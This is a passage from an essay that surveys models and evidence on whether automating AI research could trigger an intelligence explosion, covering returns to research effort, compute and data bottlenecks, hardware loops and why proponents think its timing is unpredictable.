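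A fixed human workforce therefore gives a growth exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth fades. This is the algebraic form of Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

Full automation changes the equation because AI then supplies the labour. If A measures how efficiently software uses compute, the amount of AI labour is the available compute C multiplied by A. A company that halves the compute each AI researcher needs can run twice as many on the same machines. Putting CA in place of L gives

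dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, this reduces to the first equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

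The value of r determines what happens after automation, but automation could also cause a large jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its possible size from OpenAI's computers, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens in attempts at research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the same computers could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and it doesn't account for whether so many could find useful work to do. But a jump like this could compress years of progress into months even if r were below 1 and the pace then started to fall.

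### Ten times faster in 17 months

In one example in their supplement, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three branches of AI research. With these values, both the growth exponent and r equal 1.39, but they match only because β is close to 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long it takes software improvements alone to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The next three doublings then take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. The supplement rounds this up to nine doublings and adds up their lengths:

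4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the same series has an asymptote at 19 months. Progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months, a hundred times faster after 18.8 months, and infinitely fast a few days later. The last two figures are not credible. The first is less extreme, since it requires software to become about 370 times better, and there may well be room for that.

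The λ value of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times faster, whereas under Jones's theory the speed should at most double. Large research groups might conceivably achieve more than their members would separately. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected this of machines, because the parts of one large machine could share all their knowledge, while human scientists have to talk to each other. But if λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly.

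The calculation also starts from today's pace, with no jump from millions of new researchers, so it could underestimate how fast progress would be. It could also overestimate the speed, because it ignores any shortage of data or of compute for experiments.

People could change the outcome by diverting some AI researchers to other work, such as safety. In the model of Li and colleagues, a company that always diverts the same share only delays the asymptote. If the share rises as AI improves, the asymptote can disappear. With the same λ and β, diverting 47% of the AI workforce when AI is ten times better than today, and 85% when it is a thousand times better, would be just enough to turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth.

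### Progress that comes in steps

Solomonoff published one of the first mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years, thanks to the work of several thousand scientists and engineers. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy still more artificial scientists. His equations reached what he called the "infinity point" in about 11 years if each year's budget could buy a tenth of such a community at the starting price, in 4.6 years with ten times that budget, and in 21.5 years with a tenth of it. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and he instead expected at least a hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

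Ord illustrates the idea with simpler numbers. If AI does the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Their speed reaches infinity after four years, as in Chalmers's example of machines that design faster successors. The gain per round stays the same, so the asymptote comes entirely from the rounds getting shorter.

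The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no rounds. It assumes that every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone thinks of it. In practice, a company has to build and train a new model before using it for research, so capability rises in steps. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Those steps are too short to matter to most listeners, but steps in AI development can last months.

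If every round takes three months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on every date and has no vertical asymptote, however large the gains. Growth could still be enormous. For example, if each AI system added A² to A, the number of digits in A would roughly double every round.

Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact conditions for an asymptote when progress comes in steps:

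- Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough.
- The gains from all the rounds must add up to more than any fixed limit.

"Fast enough" is a strict requirement. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take two years in total. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date. Success on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other, so this second case would have no asymptote even if every round multiplied A by 2^A. But if the rounds shrank only slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, there would be an asymptote even if the nth round added just 1/n to A.

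Li and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. They keep the λ and β from the tenfold calculation but assume that an improvement takes three months to reach the AI research workforce. The asymptote at 19 months disappears, as it would with any fixed delay, but growth is still extremely fast. In the long run, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had risen a thousandfold by some date well into the process, it would have risen about a millionfold six months later, and about a trillionfold six months after that.

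So growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. This is rare in smooth models, but it happens, for instance, when dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord argues that such growth is the usual case when progress comes in steps. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the models economists normally use, this would mean that A was approaching an asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, A would never become infinite.

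Neither I.J. Good's argument nor the claim that years of progress could fit into months depends on a vertical asymptote. Ord's result mainly rules out predicting a date from the point where a curve goes vertical.

### From human speed to machine speed

AI may greatly shorten generation times, the time each round of a feedback loop takes, but Ord thinks they probably have a minimum. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pre-training now takes months, and a successor to the best current chip-making machines could take decades.

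A floor on generation time limits how fast AI can grow. Suppose each round makes AI 20% better. With a round every six months, A grows by 44% a year. With a round every month, it grows almost ninefold. Growth speeds up while the rounds are getting shorter, but once they stop getting shorter it settles into a new exponential. Ord describes four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential progress, as in recent decades.
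2. AI does more and more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and progress is exponential again at a much higher, machine-driven rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens out.

The third phase assumes that each round still improves AI by a constant percentage, but rising difficulty could prevent this. The ceiling may also be lower than the highest possible level of intelligence. Ord lists several possible lower ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and a lack of training data about things that nobody writes down. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, so it is risky to assume that one would produce a near-perfect reasoner.

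The first three phases would be enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous even if it made research only ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant. But he said in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

### Software, chips and factories

The equations so far hold compute constant, so they describe only the software loop. Forethought compares this loop with two chip loops, using estimates it calls very rough.

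| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Fitting out factories and making the new chips: many months | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

The chances don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. Room for improvement is how far each loop could raise "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

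AI will probably automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies can collect data on their own work. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that experts pass on in person, while chip production needs mining, construction and advanced robots. The delays get longer in the same order. A chip factory can start making a new design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

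The slowest loop, in which robots build both robots and factories, is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build about twice as much without any new ideas, so even small improvements in robot design would make the loop accelerate. The software loop accelerates only if new ideas come fast enough to outweigh their rising difficulty. Past progress in chip technology favors acceleration. Each doubling of research inputs led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar, though those inputs included spending on equipment as well as researchers. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together and 90% for all three.

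Even if software improvements alone don't produce an explosion, one could therefore still happen later. Forethought describes three possibilities. In the gradual scenario, AI progress accelerates only once all three loops are running, starting from roughly its early-2020s pace. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly about a thousandfold, then stalls until chips and factories catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops. Forethought considers Bostrom's idea of a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because training alone takes about three months and compute is limited.

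Loops can also reinforce each other when none is strong enough alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research and chips. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a column on this work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

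The 13% figure comes from a version of the model in which tasks that only humans can do never hold back the rest. That assumption is convenient, but the column says such bottlenecks probably matter. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers brings less and less growth unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly. Even past the threshold, an explosion could take decades if the loops were barely strong enough to cause one. The model therefore gives good reason to count the loops together, but much weaker reason to expect an explosion once AI can do 13% of the work.

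### More researchers or better ones

When A rises in the standard equation, a company can run more AI researchers, but none of them becomes cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. He thinks it might be a lower bound on what would happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he says nobody modelling efficiency has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues try to include more capable AI by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

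In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating the number of researchers as a substitute for their ability. Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. He defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work AI gets done on them per unit of compute.

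If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes almost unlimited on the tasks that AI can do, but people still have to do the others. If research needed every task in fixed proportions, automating 90% of them could speed it up at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Tadepalli assumes that plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, and his central value for this substitution gives a limit of about 370-fold. That limit rises only when AI learns to do more tasks.

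Now suppose only capability improves. AI can do more and more tasks, but the same computers have to run all of them. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, it can never get more work than 2,000 researchers would do, whatever share of tasks AI can do. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress. Each has its own version of r, both have to be above 1, and the lower one determines how fast progress accelerates.

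Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). These estimates meet both conditions, though only barely for efficiency, and the uncertainty is large. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered and noisy evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of cases. If efficiency does have the lower returns, the main obstacle is making AI cheaper to run rather than teaching it more tasks.

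The capability estimate is weaker than it looks. It relies on METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. From this, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. But some short tasks may be hard for AI, such as choosing which experiment to run. Ord also notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test, not that it had become infinitely intelligent.

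Tadepalli's model also reveals little about superintelligence. It measures capability only by tasks that people can already do, so if AI became far better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would represent this as the same work done more cheaply. It also cannot show what would happen after full automation, because some share of the work always stays with humans. The standard equation assumes full automation from the start, but neither model describes minds that have ideas no number of human researchers would have had, which was the possibility that interested Good.

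### Where the equations break down

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow the loop: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs. Their equation includes only diminishing returns. Ord's work on generation time addresses slow processes, and Tadepalli's model partly addresses tasks that are hard to automate. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute needed to test their ideas, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. No model discussed here combines all four frictions.

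The equations also treat λ and β as constants, but no law requires the difficulty of doubling software quality to rise by roughly the same factor each time. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster and far more researchers than any field has ever had. Some problems can only be solved one after another, so a billion researchers might finish them no sooner than a million would.

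The equations can still be useful. Ord points out that exponential curves describe the early growth of many populations well, although every such population eventually stops growing. A curve with an asymptote could likewise fit AI progress for a while. If it fitted for only two years but AI improved a thousandfold in that time, it would have described most of the progress that mattered.

Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to about two thousand years of data. According to Li and colleagues, the model predicted that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. The equation did not account for people deciding to have fewer children.

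## What is known about returns and bottlenecks

Once AI does all the research, the software loop speeds up if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. No company has such a loop yet, so researchers have to estimate r from years when people did the research. They also have to judge how much shortages of compute, data or time would slow the loop, because the standard estimates of r don't account for them.

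### Estimates of r

When a field grows steadily, r is the number of times its software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If research effort doubles while the software becomes four times as efficient, r is 2. Estimating r therefore requires the growth rates of both efficiency and effort.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares efficiency gains in several fields. The compute needed to train an image recognition system of a given quality halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It halved every four to six months for translation, every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though these figures come from rougher analyses of shorter periods. For language models, one estimate found that training compute halved every eight months. Another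 found that the cost of running a model halved every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins caused some of that fall. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) fitted Jones's equation to three branches of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each branch. They also tried a method that uses the staff and compute of a single company, OpenAI. The table adds an older estimate for computer chess, which Tadepalli lists for comparison.

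| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | Tadepalli |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | about 0.96 | none | Ho and Whitfill |

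All three central estimates from paper counts are above 1, which favours acceleration. But two of the three intervals include values well below 1, and the interval for language models only just excludes them. The central estimate for chess is below 1, and chess has the best data, because ratings record how good the programs were each year, while the other fields have only an average rate of progress.

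Ho and Whitfill get the OpenAI figure by dividing the logarithm of growth in training efficiency by the logarithm of growth in research effort. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they give it two-thirds of the weight, which puts growth in total research effort at about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, so the figure is 1.10 divided by 1.15, or 0.96.

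### Weaknesses in the data

Compute grew enormously during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress that the equation attributes to researchers may have come from the extra compute or depended on it. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias r upwards, so r would be lower in a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

Paper counts could bias r in either direction. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors, but Ho and Whitfill describe it as a count of papers.) Language researchers borrow from other fields. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work, while a count of all AI papers would include much that never helped language models. The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing research grew faster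 or slower than the counted research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, their OpenAI figure overstates the growth in effort, and the true r is higher.

Most estimates also leave out post-training. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single post-training technique often improved performance in some domain as much as using five times more training compute would have. Including such gains would raise r. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

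Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency is improving. The usual figure for language models is threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would multiply r by 2.5 to 3.7. But matching a known result may be much easier than achieving it first, so these figures may be a poor guide to progress at the leading company.

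This disagreement matters more than any other in Tadepalli's model. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning his other five inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

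AI research needs compute as well as labour, because researchers have to test their ideas. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Labour and compute might be substitutes, since better researchers can design smaller experiments and waste fewer of them. But they might be complements, since at some point a company has to test whether an idea works in a large model.

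Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses about σ% more compute per worker. With compute fixed, there are three cases:

- If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1, as in the standard equation.
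- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. With a share of one-third, r would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. Research effort then has a ceiling, however many AI researchers a company runs, and the loop can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last case fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI. The middle case already counts against the hypothesis. Ho and Whitfill point out that it would divide all their estimates by three, lowering even the figure for language models to 0.63.

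Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model. The first counts all research compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. The second counts the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. Economic theory rules out a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

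The second version would stop a software-only explosion even though better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten experiments at the scale of its largest training run, and its AI researchers discover an algorithm that is twice as efficient. Each experiment now achieves twice as much, but so does the largest training run. An experiment that matches the new frontier therefore uses as many chips as before, and the company can still run only ten. If researchers could learn just as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, the company could run 10,000, but that number would also stay fixed unless researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments. If experiments didn't have to keep up with the frontier, better algorithms would give the company both more AI researchers and more experiments from the same chips.

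The data can't settle which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments, nearly the opposite split. A constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-scale experiments, the input the second version is meant to study, never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

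Even if labour and compute are complements, the ceiling on the speed of software progress might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case of mild complementarity, with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. A year's progress would then take 12 days, which is easily enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. With a σ close to zero, there would be hardly any speed-up.

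A company could directly investigate how much its research progress depends on compute and staff. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

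Some of the best algorithms may need a lot of compute to be worth using. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, made training only 7.9 times more efficient in small models. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, still left the total gain below 100-fold.

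They then compared the two designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending these trends to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data contributes a factor of 3.7.
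- Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6.

The first two depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve LSTMs at large scale, which would shrink the gap.

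*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) looked for changes in how strongly performance improves with scale and found them negligible. It relied on statistics from published models, in which newer algorithms tend to come with more compute. Controlled experiments can separate the two, so they are better evidence on this point, at least for the sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested.

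If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the estimates of r are probably too high for a company with fixed compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the Gundlach results imply that efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Replacing the usual threefold figure with 1.5 would cut the r for language models from 1.89 to about 0.7. This calculation is pessimistic because it uses the small-scale rate, and a leading company's fixed stock of compute would still be very large.

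Past efficiency gains may also be of little use for estimating current ones. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger models of one modern type without changing the algorithm. The models would seem to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but they would show no gain when compared with an ordinary transformer. Small experiments could also miss an advance comparable to the transformer, because its advantage might appear only in large models. That would support the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

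Cunningham and colleagues offer an explanation more favorable to a software loop. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that could use it. A company that couldn't get more chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the ones it has, as academic researchers with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but no leading company has had to try it.

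### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. If most of it is, AI might have less room to speed up progress by inventing algorithms alone. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. The main workaround is to post-train a model on its own successful attempts at problems. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and it should work for parts of AI research. It is harder in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI can also filter data and design training exercises, though Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pre-training text gives only a one-time boost.

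Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. They think this obstacle can be overcome if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough, but they have no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

The easy gains may run out even within the tasks that AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Its returns fell much faster than those from paying people, who cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result comes from a single run on one problem, but it fits the idea that agents find the easy improvements and then stop making progress.

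AI's improvements to its own training could produce a temporary burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. A spurt could also end because an algorithm was already close to its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Someone who saw only the first few months of a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

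Finally, training a leading model can take three months or more. One workaround is to keep improving the same model through post-training. Another is to use better algorithms to shorten each training run, which Forethought thinks could let progress keep accelerating. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either workaround would help.

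### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones kept improving at their old pace. This would happen if, for instance, better algorithms were enough to make AI superhuman at optimising software, but other work required data that nobody had collected.

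They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably include other work whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics and much of programming. There could be many mathematical discoveries while messier fields progress slowly, which would be a long way from superintelligence. But a narrow system might discover, say, a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which could also improve its broad capabilities. So the distinction gives a reason to doubt that rapid progress in AI research would immediately transform everything else, and a weaker reason to doubt that it ever would.

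### The 15% threshold

Estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop can already sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026.

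The calculation multiplies three quantities:

- **How much efficiency rises with research effort.** Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, so 1% more effort brings 1% more efficiency.
- **How much capability rises with efficiency.** Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same. One point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency.
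- **How much research effort rises with capability.** This is the unknown.

If one more point takes 15% more efficiency, which in turn takes 15% more research effort, then each new point has to raise research effort by at least 15% to supply the effort needed for the next one. Anthropic, for example, would reach this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

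For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the figure for the recent past. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of this period, because the evidence was inconclusive. They then use a later survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have needed to rise roughly tenfold.

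The 9% average is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also believe that recent models have added more per point than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

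The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that efficiency triples every year. One estimate that includes post-training is tenfold growth. If research effort still triples, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. The 2.1-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues could account for would raise the threshold to about 23%. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but efficiency isn't, each gain in efficiency takes more effort, and the threshold is higher.

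The calculation therefore supports only the weak conclusion that the loop was probably not sustaining its own acceleration on average between early 2025 and mid-2026. In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite the same work when they write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

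## Why proponents say the date cannot be predicted

Even exact values for λ and β would not be enough to predict when an intelligence explosion would happen. The equations apply only once AI does all the research, and nobody knows when that will be. Many proponents therefore call the date unpredictable, though they are confident about where the process would lead.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares base this position on the distinction between easy calls and hard calls in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An easy call is a prediction that comes true on almost every path events could take. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. You can safely predict that your lottery ticket won't win, even though nobody can predict which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will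 melt, although nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes. A hard call depends on the details of the path. In a passage that appears in the essay *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints." They think it is fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually build a technology that the laws of physics allow, and much harder to predict when.

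Quirk likes the distinction but objects that the comparison with physics implies the confidence of a natural law. The complaint is fair, because we can work out the odds of a lottery by counting tickets, and people have watched many ice cubes melt, but nobody has counted the paths to superintelligence. The examples show that an outcome can be more predictable than its timing, but not that this outcome is. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that easy calls can fail. It would have been an easy call that Vesna Vulović would die in a 1972 plane crash, but she survived it.

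Their main example of a hard call comes from the physicist Leo Szilard. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* recounts that he was crossing a street in September 1933 when he realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission, so he didn't know whether such an element existed. By 1939 he knew enough to write a letter warning the American government about nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the book's website, that he could not have said in the letter that the first weapon would be ready for testing in six years.

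Szilard could not name a year, but he could still say something useful about timing. In the letter, which Albert Einstein signed, he described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as almost certain "in the immediate future". Fermi's team produced one about three years later.

The other example is Wilbur Wright, who misjudged his own field. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he predicted that powered flight would take a thousand years, and two years later the *New York Times* suggested at least a million. The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days after that article. The thousand-year figure comes from the biographer Fred Kelly, whose account of the brothers' journey home from their 1901 gliding experiments O'Malley quotes in *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not*. Wright himself gave a smaller figure in a 1908 speech, reproduced by Great Aviation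 Quotes. He said he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that the mistake had put him off making predictions ever since.

Wilbur Wright's estimate that human flight was fifty years away was 25 times too long, though he was one of the two people who knew most about the problem. But it was a remark after a disappointing season, not a considered forecast, and people remember it because it was so wrong. Experts also predict too early, as I. J. Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

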